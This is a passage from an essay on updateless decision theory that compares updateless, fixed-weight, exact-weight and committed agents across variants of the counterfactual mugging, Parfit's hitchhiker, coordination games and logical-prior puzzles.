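Nesov, who invented the counterfactual mugging, describes updateless choice as a kind of trade between agents who know different things, in which nobody's preferences change. He makes this comparison in comments under Stastny's post and under *Decisions*, an essay on how choice fits into a deterministic world.

An agent that makes an updateless decision sets aside some of what it knows. Nesov compares this to becoming a different, more ignorant agent, but the agent can follow that other agent's advice without becoming it. It chooses *whose* decision to follow before looking at what that decision is. Versions of the agent that have seen different things can coordinate by all following the same adviser, which Nesov calls their "updateless core".

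His example has three parties. O knows that the hundredth digit of pi is odd, E is a hypothetical agent who knows that it is even, and U doesn't know either way. Even if O thinks that no sane E exists, O has a reason to consider E's wishes when agreeing on a shared policy, because E matters to U, who can't rule E out, and U matters to O.

Nesov thinks such agents could make many small contracts instead of following one universal policy. This would avoid the practical problem that an adviser who knows too little may be unable to work out a good policy or even say what the agent wants. Using small contracts also leaves the agent to decide how much its adviser should know.

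This reading doesn't easily explain why the tails self should agree to the bargain. In the original counterfactual mugging, the tails self pays and the heads self collects. If each cares only about its own branch, the tails self gets nothing in return.

It becomes a trade if Omega also runs the mirror-image game on the same toss, asking for $100 on heads and paying $10,000 on tails to anyone who would have paid on heads. If both selves pay, each ends up with $10,000 − $100 = $9,900. If neither pays, each gets nothing. Since the two selves reason the same way, a selfish tails self can expect its counterpart to make the same choice, so it has a reason to pay even if it doesn't care about the heads branch.

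In Nesov's own mugging, the tails self needs some other motive, such as concern for the heads self or loyalty to U, who approved of paying before the toss. We can then write the contract as a sum of what the two selves receive, weighted by their prior probabilities. This is the updateless formula again, except that P(w) now measures how much say each self had in the agreement. The justification for giving the heads self half the say is still that the coin was fair.

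### Whether an earlier self can bind a later one

The philosopher Brian Hedden denies that reason requires loyalty to an earlier self. In *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), he argues that what you ought to think at a given time doesn't depend directly on what you thought at other times, and that your beliefs about your own past or future attitudes should play the same role as your beliefs about other people's. He compares a physicist who changes his mind about quantum mechanics several times a day with a conference of physicists who disagree. Only the fickle physicist seems irrational. Hedden's explanation is that the physicists at the conference have different evidence, while the fickle one has the same evidence all day.

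Hedden supports this with a case in which a machine in New York destroys a woman's body and creates exact duplicates of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. What the woman in Los Angeles should believe depends on her evidence, not on whether she is the same person as the woman in New York. But the usual rule for updating says that *your* new probabilities must fit *your* old ones, so applying it requires settling whether the two women are the same person. Hedden therefore rejects it as a basic rule and requires only that your beliefs fit your present evidence. On his view, someone who has seen tails should be certain of tails because of what they know now, and their beliefs need not fit their old prior.

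That paper deals only with belief, but Hedden applies the view more broadly. In *Reasons without Humans*, a review of Hedden's book on the subject, Lenman quotes the thesis that every requirement of rationality concerns a single time.

DiGiovanni uses this idea to pose a dilemma for defenders of updateless choice. If the earlier self can bind the later one, it should do so, and we don't need a special theory to explain why. If it has only formed an intention, the later self has no more reason to comply than other people have to follow a social norm just because you've announced that you approve of it. DiGiovanni agrees that it might be worth convincing yourself in advance that updateless choice is rational, but denies that this would make it rational.

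The best-known case against him is Parfit's hitchhiker, after the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are stranded in the desert without cash and will die unless you reach a city. A selfish driver who is very good at predicting people will take you there only if he expects you to pay him $10,000 on arrival. Once you are in the city, he can't make you pay. Causal and evidential agents would both keep the money, so he leaves them in the desert.

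The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that in the desert he would be willing to strap on a bomb that would blow off his arm in the city if he didn't pay. He asks why he shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. If the bomb costs $500, someone who can keep a commitment without it arrives in the city $500 better off than someone who can't, and also survives when no bombs are available.

DiGiovanni answers with the story of the mother in the city whom the driver asks to burn $5. For someone who has already arrived, Carlsmith's question is as odd as asking the mother why she doesn't just burn the money. This is a good answer to someone deciding at the cash machine, who gains nothing from a skill they could have used in the desert, but a weaker one to someone still in the desert, for whom the ability to pay without a bomb is plainly worth having. Carlsmith suspects that little remains to argue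 about, since everybody agrees that it's better to be the sort of person who pays, and the disagreement may be only over whether to call the payment rational.

Whether people can commit themselves like this is also a factual question. The essay on commitment maintains that they can, and compares it to telling yourself to get up early and then getting up when you don't feel like it. DiGiovanni thinks everyday cases like this work because the later self has reasons of its own. By the time you have worked up the willpower to go to the gym, exercising is less unpleasant than turning round and going home. If you have promised to keep a friend's secret, your conscience makes you want to keep it. He can't imagine talking himself into leaving $1,000 in an open box and then really feeling worse about taking it than about leaving it.

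Another reply, *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017), accepts that most norms concern a single time but argues for an exception, which is that reason requires people to fill in the details of their partial plans. The general commitment behind Son of X is extremely partial, since it doesn't mention Omega, deserts or cash machines, so the later self would have to fill in a lot. But this norm would mainly help people who still have the plan, and the person at the cash machine is wondering whether to drop it.

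DiGiovanni's dilemma is a problem mainly for the general commitment, because only that one of Stastny's motives depends on the authority of an earlier self. Someone who cares about the heads world, or suspects that they are Omega's simulation, has a reason to pay given their current values and beliefs. So does an agent that has rewritten its utility function, and in that case the earlier self has bound the later one. The earlier self has also bound the later one when a machine has replaced its policy, since the machine has nothing left to decide.

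People can't edit themselves so precisely, and DiGiovanni worries that many who think they have committed themselves have only formed an intention. They would then suffer the disadvantages of acting updatelessly without the benefits, because a good predictor would have seen that they could still change their minds. In the hitchhiker's case, the driver has already made that judgement by the time payment comes up. If he predicts as well as the story says, nearly everyone who reaches the cash machine will pay, including those who arrive thinking that it would be irrational.

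## Choices that tell the two apart

Nesov's prize is so large that nearly any reason for paying is strong enough. Cases with other prices, odds and dates reveal more about an agent's reasons, and four agents can face the same series of them. All four began by wanting only money for themselves. They share a prior and accept that a good predictor's forecasts depend on their choices.

- The updateless agent ranks policies by the prior and follows the best one.
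- The fixed-weight agent updates, but it has rewritten its utility function so that a dollar for a counterfactual self counts as 50 cents, whatever the odds.
- The exact-weight agent also updates, but after each observation it recalculates its caring weights by the formula P(w)/P(x).
- The committed agent was an ordinary updating agent until New Year's Day, when it made the general commitment that turned it into Son of X.

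To identify the fixed-weight agent, we have to look at how its choices respond to changes in the problem, because its preferences need not contradict each other. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) proves that a utility function can depend on what would have happened under other decisions and still satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, the usual conditions for treating someone as an expected utility maximiser. The description of each outcome only has to include those alternatives.

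### Prices and odds

In 2014 Dai asked what would happen if the prize were $101 instead of $10,000. The updateless agent still pays, for an average gain of 0.5 × 101 − 0.5 × 100 = $0.50. The exact-weight agent gives the heads world a weight of 1 and scores paying at −100 + 101 = 1, so it pays too. The committed agent also pays if the prediction and the toss came after New Year's Day. The fixed-weight agent scores paying at −100 + 50.50 = −49.50 and refuses. Any agent that gives the heads world a weight below 100/101, or about 0.99, would also refuse.

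Dai raised the case because he found it hard to accept being fully updateless, which would leave him with no selfishness. He wondered whether a utility function might have two parts, an updateless one about other people and one about oneself that changes with each observation. Someone like that would let Omega take $100 from a charity on tails so that the charity could have $101 on heads, but wouldn't give up $100 of their own so that a counterfactual self could have $101.

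If the prize is $10,000 again but the coin has only one chance in a thousand of landing heads, paying gains 0.001 × 10,000 = $10 on average and costs 0.999 × 100 = $99.90, so the updateless and committed agents both refuse. The exact-weight agent also refuses, because it gives the heads world a weight of 0.001/0.999, which makes the prize worth about $10 to it. The fixed-weight agent values the prize at $5,000 and pays. Over a thousand such tosses, it would pay about $99,900 and collect about $10,000.

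Raising the fixed weight to 1 would correct its answer to Dai's question but not its answer to this one. Answering both correctly would require a weight both above 0.99 and below 0.01.

The odds can also change during a problem. *Doubts about Updatelessness* describes a mugging that depends on a hidden bit. If the bit is 0, Omega asks for $1, and if it is 1, Omega gives $2 to anyone who would have paid. Before the game, the agent may look at another bit that matches the hidden one 75% of the time. An agent that doesn't look does best by always paying, which averages 50 cents. An agent that looks and pays only if the visible bit is 1 averages 0.5 × (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1) = 62.5 cents.

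So an updateless agent has good reason to learn the visible bit, as long as Omega leaves that bit unchanged when it works out what the agent would have done. The exact-weight agent makes the same choices. If Omega asks it for $1, the excluded world has a weight of 3 when the visible bit is 1 and one third when it is 0, so the agent pays when the bit is 1 and refuses when it is 0. An agent with a fixed weight treats both cases the same. It is indifferent at a weight of 0.5, always pays at a higher weight, and never pays at a lower one.

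### Coordination

Dai's 2010 coordination problem involves no counterfactual selves. Omega copies an agent, shows one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2, and has each choose A or B without communicating. They get $20 between them if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

Each copy wants the other to have the money as much as it wants it for itself, so their preferences already agree completely. But a copy that compares single acts has no reason to favour A over B. If it breaks the tie alphabetically, so does the other copy, and they both choose A. More concern for each other wouldn't prevent this.

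An agent that compares policies has four to consider. "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2" are each worth $20, and the other two are worth nothing. If the agent breaks the tie alphabetically, it chooses "A on 1, B on 2". In McAllister's version of the rule, the agent can do the whole calculation before it receives any input, so both copies reach the same policy and each carries out a different half of it.

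One commenter argued that comparing single acts could also work if the agent made good enough forecasts. The commenter required each copy's forecasts to be certain and accurate, and to stay accurate if we changed only one copy's answer. Any forecasts that meet these conditions lead the copies to choose differently. But two sets of forecasts meet them, so the agent's builder must still pick one. Another participant doubted that the agent should be certain, because nothing in the problem lets it infer what its copy will do.

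Dai also posed a harder version, in which the agents reason alike but want different things. If they choose differently, one gets 5 and the other 4, and who gets the 5 depends on who chooses what. If they choose alike, both get nothing. The agents prefer different policies, and if each acts on its favourite, they choose alike. A change of preferences would help here, because if each agent valued the other's payoff as much as its own, both successful policies would score 9 and the agents could again break the tie alphabetically.

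### Help with no return

Suppose an agent much like ours has broken down by the road, and $100 from our agent would save it $300. There is no predictor, the stranded agent can't repay the money, and nothing our agent receives in any world depends on whether it stops to help. Our agent's prior also gave it no chance of being the one that broke down.

The updateless agent has no reason to stop, because the policy of helping costs it $100 in some worlds and never earns it anything. The exact-weight agent and the committed agent drive past for the same reason. The fixed-weight agent's choice depends on how it described its counterfactual selves when it rewrote its utility function. If it described them only as "the agent I would have been had a coin landed otherwise", it also drives past. If its description covers any agent that thinks as it does, it values the repair at $150 and stops.

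So changing an agent's preferences can lead it to help when even the best policy for its original goals would not. By those original goals, stopping only loses $100, so a money-maximiser would have no reason to make the change unless others rewarded it for having kinder preferences.

Suppose instead that each agent had an even chance of being the one to break down, and that each decides as the other would. Helping is then worth 0.5 × 300 − 0.5 × 100 = $100 to each of them before the journey, so two selfish updateless agents would stop for each other. A passer-by who saw one of them pay for the repair couldn't tell whether it cared about the stranded agent without knowing whether either agent could have been the one to break down.

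### Ten sleepers

In another puzzle, an experimenter puts ten selfish people to sleep, wakes one at random and offers that person a choice of two buttons. Button 1 gives a mild shock, after which everyone goes home. Button 2 gives a candy bar, but the experimenter then wakes the other nine in separate rooms and offers them the buttons too. For them, button 1 does nothing and button 2 gives the same shock. Suppose that nobody who wakes can tell whether they are the first, that all ten would make the same choice, and that a candy bar is worth 1 and a shock −1.

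| Policy | Value before falling asleep | Chance of being woken to choose | Value to someone who has updated on being woken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press button 1 | 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1 | 0.1 | −1 |
| Press button 2 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8 | 1 | −0.8 |

The updateless agent presses button 1, and so does the committed agent if it committed before falling asleep. The fixed-weight agent presses button 2, because its counterfactual selves who sleep through the experiment get nothing and add nothing to either score.

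Here, as in transparent Newcomb, the policy affects the chance of the observation. If the exact-weight agent divides each policy's score by that policy's own chance of being woken, it gets −1 for button 1 and −0.8 for button 2, so it presses button 2. If it divides both scores by the same number, it presses button 1, but its weights no longer come from updating on being awake. In cases like this, it is hard to call the agent an updating agent with unusual concerns.

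### A coin older than the agent

In 2010, Fallenstein considered a version with a much older coin toss. Omega says that it tossed the coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green if the coin had landed the other way. The sky is blue, and Omega wants $100. Fallenstein argued that you shouldn't pay, because everyone has always seen a blue sky, so nobody has ever been in a position to gain by becoming someone who pays.

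By 2014 Fallenstein had changed his mind. If the coin had landed the other way, the people who see a blue sky would never have existed, but Omega's forecast of their choices would still have determined what the people under the green sky received. Those merely possible people would have made a harmful mistake if they had reasoned that they were conscious and therefore real, and that other worlds didn't matter. Fallenstein thought we couldn't reserve this reasoning for people who really exist, since merely possible people reason in the same way.

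If its prior gave the two colours equal chances, the updateless agent pays. The exact-weight agent then gives the green world a weight of 1 and also pays. So does the fixed-weight agent, because half of $10,000 is far more than the payment. The committed agent refuses because it already knew the colour of the sky on New Year's Day. It can still resolve to pay if it ever sees a green sky, which costs it nothing and would earn it $10,000 if Omega had arranged the game the other way round.

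*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* treats choices like these as cooperation with one's past self, and claims that this gives the same results as the theories it recasts. The results differ for Fallenstein's coin, at least for an agent whose prior predates everything it knows, because nobody has a past self who was unsure about the sky. Dating the commitment earlier would remove the difference only if the agent could have committed before it had any evidence.

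### A mugging over a digit of pi

Nesov also replaced the coin with a mathematical fact. Omega asks for $100 because the 10,000th digit of pi is even. If it had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to anyone who would have paid if it were even.

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* compares a weak agent that can't calculate the digit with a strong one that finds it as obvious as 1 = 1. It seems that the weak agent should pay and the strong one should refuse. But suppose the weak agent has to build the strong one and will get its winnings. Its design decision is then a bet that wins $10,000 or loses $100 at even odds, so it builds a strong agent that pays rather than one that refuses.

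The proposed solution is a *logical prior*, a set of weights over mathematical possibilities that the agent inherits from builders who couldn't yet rule them out. The agent considers one theory that adds "the digit is even" to ordinary arithmetic and another that adds "the digit is odd", although one of them contradicts itself. It samples proofs in both theories, favoring shorter ones, and uses them to estimate how much it would receive from running a given program. It then chooses a program rather than an act, which lets it pay in the mugging but still calculate the digit first when offered a plain bet.

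The updateless agent thus pays if its prior treats the digit as uncertain, and the exact-weight agent does the same. The committed agent pays if it hadn't worked out the digit by New Year's Day. It would then pay over a digit of pi but not over Fallenstein's sky, whereas an updateless agent whose prior includes all of mathematics would pay over the sky but not the digit. To predict the fixed-weight agent's choice, we would have to decide whether a self in a contradictory world counts as a counterfactual self.

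It is also unclear what Omega is supposed to predict. One objection to *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* was that, if the digit is really odd, nothing settles what you would do after checking it and finding it even, because a correct check would find it odd. A proposed answer was that Omega could look for the shortest proof. If "the digit is even, so the agent pays" has a much shorter proof than "the digit is even, so the agent refuses", Omega should expect payment. Nesov himself suggested taking the agent's program, replacing the calculation of the digit with the answer "even", and seeing what the program does.

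*Doubts about Updatelessness* questions whether such an edit can work. A capable agent may calculate the digit in many ways, some of them hard to recognise. If Omega misses the relevant calculations, the edited agent still knows the true digit. It can then infer that it is inside Omega's forecast, where paying costs it nothing, so it pays. If Omega finds and changes those calculations, the edited agent believes the false digit and refuses. Omega would therefore reward one agent and not another because of how they calculated the digit.

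The essay concludes that such problems are more about controlling the predictor's calculation than about caring for impossible worlds. The two motives lead to different acts. Someone who cares about an impossible self will pay even after confirming that the true digit is on the losing side. Someone who only wants Omega to forecast payment would rather pay inside the forecast and refuse in reality, if they can tell whether they are in the forecast.

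*Should logical probabilities be updateless too* suggested that a logical prior might express its builder's "logical degrees of caring". A commenter on the post objected that people can care about the things that mathematical statements describe, but not about the statements themselves, which are only part of our map of those things.

### Learning that the prior was bad

All these cases take the prior as given, but a prior can be bad. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024), Demski imagines an agent whose prior gave it an even chance of ending up on Earth or in Lizard World. The lizards value updating for its own sake and reward anyone whose policy is to choose as an updating agent would, including on Earth. If the reward is large enough, the updateless agent refuses to pay Omega on Earth. No experience of Earth will change its mind, because the agent never lowers the weight it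 gives to Lizard World.

One commenter objected that an updating agent can have a silly prior too, such as an expectation that a god will reward it after death for never eating apples. Demski replied that evidence can lead an updating agent to doubt the god, whereas only the starting weights matter for the updateless agent.

Even a sensible prior can lead to choices that feel wrong. Demski also imagines that Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. All four agents, having paid the first time, would keep paying as long as they could afford it. Demski suspects that many people would feel foolish by the hundredth week. As an alternative, he sketches a bargain between the heads self and the tails self. Each starts with $500, Omega will come five times, and they choose the number of payments that maximises the product of their final wealth. Two payments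 give 20,500 × 300 = 6,150,000 and three give 30,500 × 200 = 6,100,000, so they choose two. No caring weights would single out two payments, since each payment changes a weighted sum of their wealth by the same amount.

A year earlier, *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, had proposed a way for updateless agents to correct their priors when they discover a possibility they had never thought of. A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. An *open-minded* one works out what prior it should have had at the start, given what it can now conceive of, and follows whichever policy still available to it is best by that prior. This isn't ordinary updating, because the agent doesn't drop the worlds that its observations exclude.

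Their example is a game of Chicken. A predictor chooses whether to swerve or drive straight on, and Alice sees his choice before making her own. If he expects her to drive on whatever he does, he swerves and she gets 0. She gets −1 if she swerves after he has driven on, and −10 if they crash. She plans always to drive on. But the predictor drives on, and it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors may be crazy and never swerve.

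If p is the probability she should have given to a crazy predictor at the start, her original plan was worth −10p, while a plan to swerve if he drove on was worth −1. She should therefore swerve if p is above one tenth. If she thinks she should have given the two kinds of predictor equal chances, p is one half and her original plan was worth −5, so she swerves.

A normal predictor who foresees this can exploit her. He drives on to make her think of crazy predictors, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid such exploitation and follow the best policy by its revised prior. They prefer following the best policy, and accept that other agents will sometimes exploit the agent that does so. In a comment on Demski's essay, one of the three added that philosophical reflection on how to choose priors could also justify revising the prior.

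Alice can say that her old prior was a mistake, but the fixed-weight agent can't say this about its concern for counterfactual selves. It may learn that the weight leads to results it used to dislike, but by its present values those results are no reason to change. The exact-weight agent can correct its weights if it calculates them from the prior each time, since a better prior then gives it better weights. If its builders stored the weights as a list of numbers, it has nothing to correct.

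This contrast assumes that an agent's current utility function defines its values. Macé and colleagues leave open whether an agent should also be open-minded about its values. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) considers this question for a superintelligent machine that must learn what humans value. Suppose humans value either puppies or rainbows, with equal probability, and the machine will soon find out which. Filling the universe with the right thing is worth 90 if it is puppies and 100 if it is rainbows. Always making rainbows is worth 50 on average, while making whatever humans turn out to want is worth 95, so an updateless machine learns what humans value and acts on it.

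But people who love puppies may also want puppies in the world where humans love rainbows, and vice versa. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbors". If people care about both worlds equally, always making rainbows is worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100, and making what people want in each world is still worth 95. The updateless machine now makes rainbows even after learning that humans want puppies. The exact-weight agent does the same, scoring rainbows everywhere at 200 and the responsive policy at 190. The updateless rule and the prior haven't changed, so the new choice comes entirely from the broader scope of the values.

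Demski's remedy is a bargain between the two hypotheses about human values. The machine considers only policies that do at least as well under each hypothesis as an ordinary updating machine would, and chooses the one that maximises the product of the gains above that level. It can no longer always make rainbows, because that would achieve nothing under the puppy hypothesis.

A commenter saw no problem to solve, because a machine whose values really are indifferent between worlds should make whatever is cheaper. Demski agreed, provided that the even split accurately describes what we want. He intended the bargain for a different case, in which our values are definitely one or the other and the split represents only our ignorance of which. He treats what humans value as a fact about the world, so uncertainty about values becomes uncertainty about the prior. On this approach, a value can be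 mistaken if the agent treats its utility function as a guess about what it values. The discussion is still small. LessWrong's index page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, lists only three posts, the newest of which is *Geometric UDT*.

### The four agents compared

In the table, the events of each case come after New Year's Day unless the row says otherwise.

| Case | Updateless | Fixed weight of 0.5 | Exact weights | Committed on New Year's Day |
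|---|---|---|---|---|
| $101 prize, fair coin | Pays | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| $10,000 prize, heads one in a thousand | Refuses | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| Copies must choose differently | Succeeds | Succeeds only if it compares policies | Succeeds only if it compares policies | Succeeds |
| Stranded agent, no chance of changing places | Drives past | Stops if its concern covers similar agents | Drives past | Drives past |
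| Ten sleepers | Button 1 | Button 2 | Button 1, if it divides both scores by the same number | Button 1 |
| Coin older than the agent | Pays | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| Digit of pi | Pays if its prior is unsure of the digit | Depends on whether impossible selves count | Pays if its prior is unsure of the digit | Pays if it hadn't worked out the digit |
| Prior turns out to be bad | Can revise it if open-minded | Has no prior behind its weight to revise | Can revise its weights if it still calculates them | Can revise it if the commitment allows |

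Each row describes a possible difference in behaviour. The differences over the price and the odds disappear once the weights follow the exact formula. The formula doesn't settle the coordination problem, which depends on whether the agent compares acts or policies. It also doesn't make an agent stop for the stranger, because the updateless agent's goals never included the stranger's money.

Even where the updateless agent and the exact-weight agent always act alike, they compute their actions differently. McAllister notes that an agent that has found its best policy doesn't need to calculate expected utility again as long as it remembers the result. So if both agents lost their record of the prior, the updateless agent could keep following its policy, but the exact-weight agent couldn't work out its next weights.
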